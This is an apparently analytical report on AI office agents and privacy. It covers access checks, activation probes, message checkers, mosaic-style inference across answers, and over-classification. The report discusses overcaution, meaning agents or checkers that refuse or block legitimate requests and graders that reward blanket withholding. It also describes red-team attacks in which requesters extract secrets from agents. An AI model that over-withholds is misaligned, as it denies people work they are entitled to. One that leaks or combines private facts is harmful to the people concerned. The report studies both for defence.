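A check outside the model doesn't depend on whether the model can or will follow the guide. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts this check between the agent and the documents. When somebody asks the agent a question, a search finds documents that might help. A program then looks up the person's role, the people they are responsible for and each document's label. It gives the agent only the documents that the person may see, so the agent can't disclose the rest. The program never reads the question, so the wording can't change what the person is allowed to see.

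Thornton and colleagues tested the program on all 2,520 pairings of 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, with 24 people. When a person wrote the labels, the program made every decision correctly, granting permission 259 times and refusing it 2,261 times. This was expected because the program simply carries out the policy. The interesting question was whether a language model could write the labels.

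Six models, tested in seven configurations, all did worse than the person. They chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of the documents, but the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Using their labels, the program released 9 to 64 combinations that it should have refused, and refused 26 to 100 that it should have allowed. GPT-5.4 had the fewest improper releases but also 100 wrong refusals, or 39% of all the legitimate requests. When the models labelled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 access decisions changed between attempts.

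One person wrote the original labels, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but that can't explain why the models' own answers were inconsistent. Thornton and colleagues' explanation is that a document's contents don't determine who may read it. A payslip is clearly about money, but it doesn't show whether the company lets team leaders see salaries. They recommend that models draft the descriptive labels and an accountable person approve the list of readers, but they haven't yet tested this combination. A guide owner and the people who apply the guide divide the work in the same way.

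For the office agent, this kind of check works well on Monday, when somebody changes the label on the announcement and everyone's agent can immediately read it. It works badly for the emails about the pump order, because each document gets a single label and the program can only release or withhold the whole thread. It also checks the person using the agent, but not the person the agent writes to. If an account manager may read a customer's contract, nothing in this design would stop the manager's agent from quoting it to a supplier.

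### Detecting improper requests inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) gave a model many proper and improper requests for private information, recorded the activations, and trained a simple classifier called a probe to tell the two apart. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the agent refuses before writing anything. For longer conversations, a second probe adds up how far each new message has moved the activations in the direction associated with improper requests, so it can catch someone who approaches a secret through a series of innocent-looking questions.

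The method is very fast. The probe for conversations added about 0.06 milliseconds per message, compared with 2.8 seconds for a set of language-model filters. In an insurance scenario, the probe for single requests caught every improper request and flagged no proper ones. Llama Guard, a general safety filter, also caught every improper request but flagged 76% of the proper ones.

Those perfect scores somewhat overstate the probe's accuracy, because the same prompt could appear in both the training and test data with a different customer profile. The test used about 80 prompts, each paired with 200 profiles. The results for whole conversations are more persuasive. The probe caught every attack in the test conversations, and with a suitable threshold it also caught, within five messages, two styles of attack it hadn't trained on.

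A company would need a separate probe for each setting, because the pattern for improper insurance requests had almost nothing in common with the pattern for improper scheduling requests. Das and Fioretto also advise retraining the probes after any further training of the model. The company has to run the model itself or use a provider that gives it access to the activations.

The more basic limitation is that NeuroFilter detects attempts to get information the requester shouldn't have. Most of the leaks in the office example begin with an honest question, and the agent reveals too much in its answer. The supplier who asks about a late delivery isn't trying to learn about someone's knee, so a filter on requests has no bad intent to detect.

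### Checking what the agent sends

Those leaks are visible in the outgoing message. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a small module that developers can add to an agent to make it more sensitive to whether a fact is appropriate to share in context. When such a checker rejects a draft, the agent usually has to rewrite and resubmit it, and each retry costs money.

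*Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) proposes a way to make this cheaper. A small model on the organisation's own computers rewrites the draft before the checker sees it, following a short contract that lists what to keep, what to make vaguer and what not to add. The system generates this contract from the user's request and the draft. If the message still fails after three rewrites, the system blocks it.

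The test used 149 email tasks, each with an ordinary version and one where the requester pressed for exact figures, raw records or sources. The baseline agent already had PrivacyChecker, so the results show the benefit of adding the rewriter.

| Measure | Checker only | Rewriter and checker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests with a leak | 17 of 149 (11.4%) | 6 of 149 (4.0%) |
| Pressing requests with a leak | 42 of 149 (28.2%) | 28 of 149 (18.8%) |
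| Paid tokens, ordinary requests | 8.7 million | 7.2 million |
| Paid tokens, pressing requests | 11.5 million | 7.3 million |
| Usable emails, ordinary requests | 85.2% | 92.6% |

The savings exclude more than a million tokens that the small model processed in each condition, which took computing time but incurred no fees. The judge that counted leaks came from the same model family as the checker, so it may miss some of the same leaks. Even by that count, nearly one in five pressing requests produced a leak that got past both stages.

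Much of the protection came from the contract. When the small model received the same drafts with only a general instruction to protect privacy, 32.2% of its rewritten replies to pressing requests leaked sensitive information, compared with 14.8% under the full contract. The system had to guess what belonged in each contract. A company with a sensitivity guide could fill in the contract from the relevant entries, and the guide's approved wording would give the small model something to write in place of the sensitive information.

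A checker also needs access to the conversation. In Kang and colleagues' airline tests, a second copy of the model reviewed each booking or refund before it went through. This raised the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed successfully in all four runs from 46% to 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 72% to 78%. With a version of the GPT 5.4 checker that had no access to the conversation, none of the 104 runs that required a legitimate action succeeded. Fixed code that checked only the details of each action reduced Claude's success to 58%, because it blocked too much. Similarly, a checker given only "the price is £70" can't determine whether the reader is the customer who pays it.

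Somebody still has to turn the guide into instructions for the checker. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), language models drafted such instructions for a personnel system and a security centre. Security engineers reviewed the drafts and put them into use after minimal changes. The guide owner should review the checker's instructions in the same way, since a mistake in them affects every message, just as a mistake in the guide would.

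### Rules and reasons

With each of these methods, the company must also decide whether to give the model only rules or to explain the reasons behind them. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which it uses in training, Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways. It kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

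In a government guide, the "Value" and "Damage" statements explain an item's classification level but can't change it. An engineer who disagrees with the reasons still has to protect the radar's range. Anthropic's document has to guide a model through conversations on every subject, so it must rely more on explanations. The office agent's task is narrower, and someone can write down most of the facts that matter.

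Giving an agent the reasons behind the rules can help it handle sentences that no entry covers, such as the one about the factory in Leeds. But the agent might also use a reason to justify breaking a rule. For example, it might decide that a customer who has already signed can't exploit another customer's price, and then send that price. It could also use the reasons to justify withholding almost anything, because nearly every fact about a business has some bearing on its negotiating position.

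There is only thin, indirect evidence on whether reasons help a model with cases that no entry covers. Kang and colleagues compared a checker that had only a checklist with one that also had the full policy. Both caught every forbidden request. With the full policy, the checker blocked 44.1% of actions instead of 60.1%, and the agent completed 44.2% of the legitimate tasks instead of 28.8%. The extra text apparently helped the checker recognise when a rule didn't apply. But that text gave the rules in full and may not have included their purposes, and the checklist-only version also had to block whenever any item was unmet.

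Liu and colleagues found that models learn a policy poorly from examples alone. Models trained only on worked cases scored zero on questions about the policy's contents. Models that first studied paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and invented situations scored 0.59 out of 1 after 1,000 worked cases, but 0.13 after 30,000. The researchers suspect that the extra cases taught the model to repeat solutions without understanding the rules. This supports teaching models more than just verdicts, although restating a rule is different from giving a reason for it.

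The *Loyal Agents* experiment comes closest to training on the "Damage" statement, because the agent's reward depended on what the other side could learn and use. When Huang and colleagues scored replies against a fixed list of secrets instead, without the other side's inferences, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. The model learned more from the consequences of a disclosure than from the list, but it never read an explanation, so the result doesn't show that adding a sentence about damage to an entry would have the same effect.

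None of these experiments compares how a model handles situations outside the guide when the same entries come with reasons and when they don't. A company could do this in an afternoon by collecting fifty questions that the guide owners answered after writing the guide, removing the entries that resulted, and checking whether the agent's answers are closer to the owners' with or without the "Value" and "Damage" statements. Until somebody has done that, the agent should treat reasons as it treats its own judgement, and use them only to narrow what it shares.

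### Matching methods to situations

A company can combine these methods, and the office agent probably needs at least two. The guide has only a handful of entries today, so all of it would fit in the agent's instructions. A check on outgoing messages would catch some of what the agent misses, and a program should control who can open the files that would do the most damage if leaked, such as the deal list.

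| Method | When a changed entry takes effect | Typical failure | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guide in the instructions | With the next task | The agent overlooks or misapplies an entry | Short guides that change often |
| Retrieved entries | Once the search index updates | The search misses an entry, or finds only half of a pair | Long guides in which each task involves a few entries |
| Training on decided cases | After another round of training | The model keeps following the old decision | Lasting habits, such as leaving out unrequested details |
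| Check on documents the agent opens | As soon as somebody changes the label | One label covers a document with mixed contents | Whole files that few people may see |
| Probe for improper requests | After training a new probe, if the change affects what counts as improper | An honest question leads to a leak | Public-facing agents on a model the company runs itself |
| Check on outgoing messages | As soon as the checker has the new entry | A hint gets through, or the checker blocks a proper message | Emails to outsiders, where nobody can undo a leak |

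## Information that becomes sensitive only in combination

A check on outgoing messages covers one message at a time, so it can miss a secret that the agent reveals across two. Suppose an employee has complained in confidence about a manager. On Monday the manager asks the office agent which department's records the hearing will need, and the agent replies that the complaint came from payroll. On Thursday the manager asks why the hearing was postponed to April, and the agent explains that the complainant was on leave in March. Neither answer names the employee, and a person checking either one might well approve it. But the manager can use the staff directory and the leave calendar to look up who in payroll was away in March, and can then probably guess who complained.

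### The test for a combination

The government's term for protecting such combinations is classification by compilation. Under DoD's definition, it applies when unclassified items together reveal an association or relationship that none of them reveals individually, and that meets the standard for classification. It also applies when classified items require a higher level together than they do separately. An official with original classification authority has to make the decision.

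DoD tells these officials to avoid classifying a collection merely because it puts a lot of information in one place, unless they can describe the damage that disclosure would do. For example, a list of all 400 employees' job titles copied from the company's website saves readers time but contains no facts that the website lacks. To restrict it, the head of personnel would have to state what a reader learns from the list and what harm follows, not just that it contains a lot of information about staff.

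The rule may be slightly too simple here, because saving an afternoon's work would help a fraudster. The exception for damage that an official can describe seems to allow for some such cases. But DoD explains that a compilation qualifies because "the whole is greater than the sum of the parts", so convenience alone shouldn't be enough.

### How two harmless facts identify a person

Of the company's 400 employees, 20 work in payroll and 16 went on leave in March. If working in payroll has no bearing on when people take leave, the expected number who fit both descriptions is:

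400 × (20/400) × (16/400) = 0.8

Monday's answer left the manager with 20 candidates, and Thursday's answer alone would have left 16. On average, fewer than one person would fit both answers, and the manager knows that at least one does.

There is a 47% chance that the complainant is the only employee who fits both descriptions. The manager knows that this particular person fits both, which leaves 19 other payroll staff and 15 other people who took leave among the remaining 399 employees. On average, about 0.7 other employees would fit both descriptions. If the manager knew only that at least one employee fits both, the chance of there being exactly one would be higher, at 67%.

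This gives the complainant little protection, because a manager who guessed at random among the people who fit would be right 71% of the time, up from 5% after Monday's answer. If the agent also mentions that the complainant works part-time, a detail that is harmless by itself, the chance that nobody else fits rises to 93%, assuming a tenth of employees work part-time regardless of department or leave dates.

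The calculation depends on the two facts being independent, and they may not be. Payroll staff might avoid taking leave in March because the British tax year ends in early April. In that case fewer people fit both descriptions, and the complainant is easier to find.

### Writing combinations into the guide

DoD requires officials to put their decisions about combinations in the guide, clearly enough for users to understand what is classified, at what level and for how long. Without those entries, an engineer who looks up each item in a paragraph will correctly find that each one is unclassified. To protect the paragraph anyway, the engineer would have to repeat the officials' analysis of what the items reveal together and what damage that could do. A general warning about combinations wouldn't help, since a nervous reader could use it to justify protecting anything.

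The company's guide could have a short table of combinations:

| Combination | What it reveals | Level | What the agent may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential complaint, with details of the complainant that together fit fewer than ten employees | Who complained | Restricted | "I can't discuss who was involved." |
| The total price of a customer's order and the number of units | The contract price | Restricted | The number of units |
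| The finance director's visits to another company, and the hiring of lawyers who specialise in acquisitions | A possible acquisition | Restricted | "The finance director is away until Thursday." |
| The published job titles of all employees | Nothing new | Open | The whole list |

The first row sets the minimum number of people that a description must fit. "Payroll" fits 20 people, so the agent may say it if the manager needs to know. The agent may not then add the March leave, because the minimum applies to the new detail combined with everything the recipient has already heard.

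The guide owner should write this table by taking each Restricted entry and asking which facts that the agent shares freely would reveal it in combination. For the acquisition, the finance director can probably list five or six in a few minutes. Nobody could check every combination in the guide, because 200 entries make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

### Protecting the guide itself

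The row about visits and lawyers would be very useful to somebody trying to find out what the company plans to buy. DoD guides carry a similar risk, because the items in a guide may together identify something critical. DoD therefore doesn't authorise the public release of unclassified guides, and it lets officials protect them as controlled unclassified information. A guide can need this protection even if every line is harmless on its own. Readers can learn from it what the organisation worries about, and the rows on combinations show them which facts to put together.

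The company should include an entry in the guide for the guide itself, letting staff and auditors read what they need for their work and keeping it from outsiders. The agent shouldn't recite the guide to anyone who asks, and it has to be careful when explaining a refusal. If it tells a manager, "I can't tell you when they were on leave, because you already know the department," the manager learns that the dates would reveal what the agent is protecting.

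A guide can't be completely secret, though, because people can't follow a rule they haven't seen. DoD requires officials to distribute guides to the organisations that use the information. An employee also can't dispute an entry about their own personnel file without knowing what the entry says. The company could publish most of the guide to staff and keep the rows about acquisitions in the finance director's supplement.

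### When the agent joins the pieces

With one search, the office agent can find information that a clerk would have to visit three departments to collect. The agent may also keep notes, so something it read in February is still available in May. It will answer the same supplier's questions every day for a year, and it won't check whether the questions share a purpose unless somebody designs it to.

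*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the resulting problem for access controls. An agent may have permission for every source it opens and still produce an answer that no single source would have revealed. It also discovers some sources as it works, so people may not know in advance which ones it will use. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) makes a similar argument about tools. It introduces a test of 1,000 cases in which the agent can infer the sensitive conclusion only by combining results from several tools, so checking permissions for each tool separately does little to prevent disclosure.

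The most careful test has been of agents' memory. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 288 invented cases, each with a secret scattered over four or five conversations. In one, the first conversation explains that a scheme with an uninformative name is a repayment plan for rent arrears at a particular neighbourhood centre. The others connect the user to the scheme and give the date of the next payment. Later the user asks for a short message to a letting office about changing a payment date. The message doesn't need to mention the arrears, the centre or the scheme.

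The researchers used a case only if it passed a test similar to DoD's. Three language models read each conversation separately, and all three had to find that it didn't support the secret. At least two of them then had to recover the secret from the full set of conversations.

Six memory systems were tested with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if the model stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts. The disclosure rate was 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the memory system. It was 22.9% when the model received all the original conversations and zero when it received no history. Every memory system also produced disclosures with each of the other small models, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%.

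The agents with memory completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks, so these rates may not apply to more capable agents. A stronger model would be better at combining clues, and perhaps also at withholding what it infers.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues supports DoD's emphasis on relationships. They replaced the names and reference codes that linked records to one another, and looked only at cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosures fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. The individual facts were still there, but the model had less evidence that they concerned the same person.

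Memory systems can also combine information when they summarise it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an office assistant. One email promised an employee £15,000 in severance pay, and another promised a colleague £25,000. The assistant's memory condensed these into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant replied, "You will receive £20,000." No source contained that figure, and the assistant had used two people's private terms to make a promise that nobody had authorised.

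Al-Tawaha and colleagues also found that such failures grew more common as memory filled up, even without an attacker. They repeated a fixed set of requests after every 200 stored interactions. In two fictional workplaces, memory led to a violation on roughly 30% to 50% of these requests when the system searched widely through old material, but often on only 10% to 20% when it favoured recent items. These rates are much higher than an office should expect, because the requests had all caused trouble in a pilot run. The trend remained when the stored interactions were shuffled, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

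### When the recipient joins them

The complainant's case is different because the agent never stated the conclusion. The manager inferred it from two pieces of information the agent supplied. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this kind of inference with several agents that each hold one table of data. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might list purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. An attacker who questioned all three agents could learn that a customer called John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he was presumably worried about his heart.

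When the defending agents could reason only from their own data, Qwen3-32B completely stopped the attacker in 31% of sensitive cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34% and GPT-5 in 71%. These results are close to a worst case because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask and whom to ask. A nosy manager would have to work out the plan, although that isn't difficult in the payroll example.

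An agent can also reveal sensitive information to someone it isn't writing to, such as a search provider. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read a company's private files and also search the web. An observer sees only the searches and tries to infer what the files contain. Six open models frequently leaked company information this way, and training a model only to do better research made the leaks worse. If the office agent looks up one firm's accounts, its pension liabilities and the competition rules for its industry in a single afternoon, the search provider could make a good guess about the acquisition.

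### Leaks that add up

Some tests count separate leaks over time, without requiring anyone to infer anything. One of these, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), gave models an average of 147 facts about each of ten invented people, then had them write messages to recipients such as a financial adviser or a doctor. A fact counted as leaked if it ever appeared in a message where it didn't belong. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and reached 25.1% when it wrote every message five times.

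A count like this can't fall as messages are added. If a fact has probability p of slipping into each message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it gets out at least once in n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 2% chance of leaking a fact, the fact has a 55% chance of leaking within 40 messages. Counting leaks across all messages is fair to the person concerned, who can't take the fact back. But the messages in CIMemories went to many different recipients, so the results don't show how much any one of them could piece together. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that the released data lacks many of its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

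Offices also have the problem that colleagues may share an agent or have agents that talk to each other. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested this with 265 workplace scenarios and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When each user had a separate agent, between 80% and 100% of runs failed. The standard is strict, since a run failed if the agents used a single fact they shouldn't have, exposed one to the wrong colleague or missed one they needed.

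Gupta and colleagues then gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol a mixture of private and shared memory. Under the strongest privacy instruction, the rate of inappropriate facts in the agents' messages to each other fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. But across three levels of instruction, the share of restricted facts that reached a colleague who shouldn't have had them rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. The agents sent fewer messages because they could read what they wanted in the shared store, where the wrong colleagues' agents could read it too. None of these leaks required inference, but the shared store gathers many facts that an agent could combine.

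### The mosaic argument

American officials have long used the same idea, known as the mosaic theory, to argue for secrecy. The theory is that intelligence services collect scraps of information from many places, and that a scrap with no value of its own may complete a picture. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes the wording that courts have taken from the Supreme Court case *CIA v. Sims*: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to somebody with a broad view of the scene.

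Supporters of withholding add that the official handling a request doesn't know which pieces of information an adversary already has, so can't rule out that the requested one is the last piece needed. They say a judge reviewing the decision knows even less and should therefore defer to the official. According to Just Security, the government has used the theory increasingly often since the attacks of 11 September 2001 to resist requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records.

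The first part is hard to dispute, as the payroll example shows. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact and says the controversy is over its use as an argument. Officials don't know what an adversary knows, and this is equally true for every document. If that ignorance justifies withholding a flight log, it also justifies withholding the canteen menu, which an analyst might use to estimate how many people work at the base.

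David Pozen made the best-known version of this criticism in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article, which Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* describes as the first detailed study of the theory. Pozen accepts that the theory is basically valid but objects that agencies have applied it far too broadly and in ways nobody could prove wrong. Charles Davis, who used to run a coalition of American freedom-of-information groups, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding whatever the government considers dangerous to national security, and that a range of agencies increasingly use it.

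DoD's compilation test is a reasonable answer to both sides. An official can treat a combination as dangerous, but must name the new fact it reveals and describe the damage, so that other people can examine the claim. A company can also test the claim, as Yang and colleagues did when they built their cases. It can give a fresh model the staff directory, the leave calendar and the agent's two answers, and ask who complained. If the model names the right person, the entry is justified. A failure proves less, because the manager may know something that the model doesn't. The guide owner can still argue for the entry, but should have to say what the manager might know.

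The office agent needs the same discipline. If it is told only to watch for dangerous combinations, it could refuse to give a supplier the loading bay's opening hours because they might reveal something to someone. It should withhold a combination if the guide lists it, or if the agent can name the protected fact the recipient would learn from it. In the second case, it should also consult the guide's owner.

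### What each remedy misses

A filter on the finished message works fairly well when the agent has combined the pieces itself. Yang and colleagues gave a second model each answer along with details of what the task allowed, and let it delete phrases or block the answer. Disclosures fell from 13.9% to zero with one memory system and from 11.1% to 0.3% with another. But the secrets it caught were complete within a single answer, and the filter would have no basis for blocking Thursday's answer about the leave.

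Naming the combinations is supposed to address this problem, and Patil and colleagues tested this approach along with several additions. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive cases in which the attacker learned nothing about the secret, and the second is the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

| What the defending agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
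|---|---|---|---|
| Their own data only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| A list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| The list and past queries | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| The list, past queries and several votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| The list, pooled histories and a vote by every agent | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

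The list of dangerous combinations made little difference on its own. An agent that knows two facts are dangerous together also needs to know whether the recipient already has one of them. Adding past queries helped GPT-5 a lot but barely helped the other two models, which suggests that a record of past queries is useful only to a model that can reason about it.

Pooling the agents' histories looks like the best compromise for Qwen and Gemini, but this may be due to the voting rule rather than the pooling. In both voting methods, one vote to block was enough to stop an answer. Qwen blocked 97.1% of sensitive cases by voting several times on its own history alone. This also made it block some harmless requests, and the other agents' histories may have helped it answer those. The list covers only combinations that somebody thought of.

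A record of what each recipient has been told would have prevented Thursday's answer if the agent had consulted it. The company should keep the record by organisation as well as by person, since two buyers at the same customer presumably talk to each other. The record still won't include what staff say on the telephone or what the recipient already knew. It is also itself a compilation, perhaps the most sensitive one the company has, so it should list guide entries and dates without the facts themselves, and only the guide owners and the software that checks messages should be able to read it.

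Limits on searches and questions are cruder. When Yang and colleagues let the agent retrieve only one stored record per task, disclosures fell to zero, as expected, because every secret in their test needed several records. But the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 20.1% to 13.2% with one memory system and from 18.1% to 16.0% with the other. Limiting how many questions a recipient may ask would not protect the complainant, because two questions were enough to expose them, and it would annoy a customer with a complicated order.

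It makes more sense to limit which sources a task can combine. The company could stop any task that has opened a complaint file from also opening the leave calendar, unless the personnel office is asking. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* recommends such limits, along with a trace of which sources contributed to each answer. It cites a monitor based on such traces that raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%, but describes the general problem as unsolved. Like a list of sensitive combinations, a rule about sources only covers the combinations someone foresaw.

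That leaves human review for the cases nobody foresaw, and software can help choose them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines what the agent has retrieved before it writes anything, and it caught 97% to 98% of the violations that memory caused. Judging by its F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.57, around half of its warnings were false alarms, so the reviewer would spend a lot of time approving harmless messages.

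The request for review should also show what the manager has already been told, because Thursday's answer alone would look as harmless to the head of personnel as it did to the agent. The request should go to the owner of the secret at risk, since a supervisor who hasn't heard of the acquisition can't see what a travel booking reveals. Even then, the head of personnel won't know what the manager has heard elsewhere, such as in the canteen.

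## Protecting too much

When the office agent asks the head of personnel whether it may explain why the hearing moved, the head of personnel is safer refusing. People will ask who approved the message if the manager works out who complained, but probably nobody will ask why a harmless date was withheld. Officials who classify documents face much the same choice, and critics have argued for decades that these officials protect too much.

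### The record on over-classification

In 2004 a Pentagon official estimated the rate of over-classification at 50%. An insider's criticism deserves some attention, but this estimate is an opinion that nobody can check against a set of documents.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* quotes ISOO's finding for fiscal year 2008 that classification was "subject to question" in over 25% of the more than 1,000 documents it examined. A questionable document isn't necessarily over-classified, because the agency may have a good reason for classifying it. In 2013, inspectors at the Environmental Protection Agency thought parts of a scientific report didn't need protection until the agency's security office explained the threat.

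That case comes from the *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), in which CIGIE, the joint council of inspectors general, brings together reviews by 13 of them. In 2013, five of the 13 found instances of over-classification, two found none and six didn't address the question. In 2016, three found instances, one found none and nine didn't address it. Because so many didn't address the question, the fall from five to three isn't evidence of improvement. The counts also don't measure how much was over-classified, since an "instance" could be a single document or a hundred.

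The most favourable result is in ISOO's *1991 Report to the President* (1992). ISOO found no over-classification among 1,461 documents from two military commands involved in the Gulf War.

| Review | Documents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO, two commands, 1991 | 1,461 | None over-classified |
| ISOO, fiscal year 2008 | More than 1,000 | Classification questionable in over 25% |
| Defense Department inspectors, 2013 | 220 | 23 misclassified or over-classified |
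| State Department inspectors, 2013 | 34 | 1 over-classified |
| Agency for International Development inspectors, 2013 | 21 | None over-classified |
| Energy Department inspectors, 2016 | 232 | 17 with major errors, including over-classification and wrong declassification instructions |
| Transportation Department inspectors, 2016 | Samples from two components | About 7.5% and 3.5% over-classified |

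Combining these samples wouldn't produce a meaningful rate for the whole government, because nobody drew the documents at random from across it. The three samples from 2013 contain 24 bad documents out of 275, or 8.7%, but including the two military commands lowers the rate to 1.4%. Some samples are also tiny. If a tenth of the aid agency's documents were over-classified, a random sample of 21 would still contain none of them about 11% of the time.

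The reviewers also counted different things. CIGIE defined over-classification as classifying information that fails one or more of the standards for classification. That definition leaves out information that should be Confidential but is marked Secret. In 1991 ISOO had separate categories for clear-cut, questionable and partial over-classification, and another for information classified at too high a level. The Defense Department's 23 documents include some that its inspectors called misclassified, which could mean they were marked too low.

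The two reviews also applied different standards, so the same document could pass one and fail the other. The 1991 reviewers worked under President Reagan's order, which told officials to err on the side of secrecy, while the later inspectors applied President Obama's, which leaves doubtful information unclassified. The Gulf War documents also came from people planning or fighting a war, so it isn't very surprising that they contained real secrets.

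Some high error rates include faulty markings, so they don't show how often documents are over-classified. The Defense Department's inspectors found discrepancies in 70% of their 220 documents, and ISOO reported an error rate of 33% for 8,418 documents unrelated to the Gulf War. ISOO also divided the number of errors by the number of documents, so a document with three faults counted three times. At the aid agency, only 5 of the 21 documents had correct markings, although none was over-classified. GAO's sample of Pentagon documents is more useful for judging how often reviewers disagree.

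Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute article that the last government-wide count of classification decisions is from 2017, when ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. ISOO then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Nobody knows how many of those derivative decisions protected too much, but the number would be large at any plausible rate. At 3.5% it would be 1.7 million in a year, and at 25% about 12 million.

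### Unequal penalties

American law lets agencies pay cash awards for accurate classification, and Obama's order lets them punish people who classify improperly. CIGIE reports that none of the 13 inspectors general found an agency that had rewarded anyone for accuracy, and none reported a sanction for an inappropriate classification decision. Some sanctions may have gone unreported, but if they were common, the inspectors general would probably have found one.

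The Agriculture Department offered no rewards because it thought training was enough. But training also teaches staff that they can face criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect classified information. An official who is unsure about a document can therefore see a small chance of losing their career if they don't classify it, and a larger chance of wasting only other people's time if they do. Even an official who believes in openness will feel pressure to classify it.

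Job evaluations could offset some of the pressure to overclassify. In a 2016 survey of 1,988 Defense Department classifiers, 82% had a security element in their evaluations. But a supervisor is much more likely to hear about a leak than about unnecessary classification, so evaluating people on "security" may add to the pressure. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, seven of nine derivative classifiers said that nobody evaluated them on classification.

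The inspectors didn't test whether rewards or penalties would change what classifiers do, and fear can't explain every case. The State Department's one over-classified document was a telegram that contained nothing classified. Its writer, who hadn't taken the mandatory training, had copied the markings from an earlier telegram. The Transportation Department's inspectors warned about paragraphs that combine several classification levels. Such a paragraph is marked at its highest level, and a later writer may copy that marking onto a harmless sentence taken from it. Managers also matter, since in 1991 ISOO found the fewest errors in agencies whose senior officials openly supported the programme.

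People make ordinary mistakes like these in both directions, protecting too little as well as too much. The unequal penalties help explain why mistakes that protect too much go uncorrected. The office that marks a telegram too restrictively isn't harmed, and the people who are may never learn that the telegram exists.

### Blocked sharing and the proposed reforms

The 9/11 Commission concluded that over-classification "interferes with accurate, actionable, and timely information sharing" (quoted by CIGIE), raises security costs and reduces public access. The Defense Department's inspectors later found inaccurate dissemination controls that could keep information from people entitled to it. Nobody has a good estimate of the total harm, because analysts can't say what they would have done with reports they never received.

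Software agents that have to work together can have the same problem. *AgentLeak* (2026) describes 50 scenarios in which strict settings stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data with one another, and the agents completed only 35% to 65% of their tasks. With such settings in the office, an agent that schedules deliveries couldn't learn from the personnel agent that the project's manager is away.

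In September 2026 Harper proposed financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify. Staff who successfully challenged a classification in good faith could receive awards. Congress would require annual public audits with standard counts, and a task force led by ISOO would define "damage to the national security" strictly. Agencies would also have to spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification.

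The audits would have to come first, because an agency can't fairly fine its leaders for a high rate of over-classification until reviewers agree on how to measure that rate. The record so far suggests that they don't agree. Congress may also do nothing. Harper points out that it largely ignored a bipartisan commission's recommendation for legislation nearly three decades ago. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has asked Congress for authority to withhold controlled unclassified information from the public, according to CBS News' July 2026 report *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

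### What a one-sided penalty does to the threshold

The rule for doubtful items shows how much difference an unequal penalty makes. As before, p is the probability that disclosing a fact would be harmful, L is the harm from a leak and W is the cost of wrongly withholding the fact. The agent should withhold when

p > W / (W + L)

If L is 9 and W is 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. Suppose a grader, the person or program that scores the agent's replies, counts only a tenth of W. The agent then scores best by withholding whenever p exceeds 0.1/9.1, or about 0.011.

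The agent then withholds facts it should share, namely those with a probability of harm between 0.011 and 0.10. Suppose 1,000 facts each have a 5% chance of being harmful to disclose. If the agent shares them all, it causes about 50 leaks, with a total harm of 450. If it withholds them all, it wrongly withholds about 950, with a total harm of 950. Sharing is better, but the grader counts the harm from withholding as only 95, so it rewards the agent for withholding. If the grader ignores wrongful withholding, the threshold drops to zero and the agent scores best by never sharing anything that carries any risk.

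An official who can lose a job over a leak, but loses nothing by over-classifying, has an incentive to protect too much. Developers who penalise a model only for leaks give it almost the same incentive.

### Training and evaluations that count only leaks

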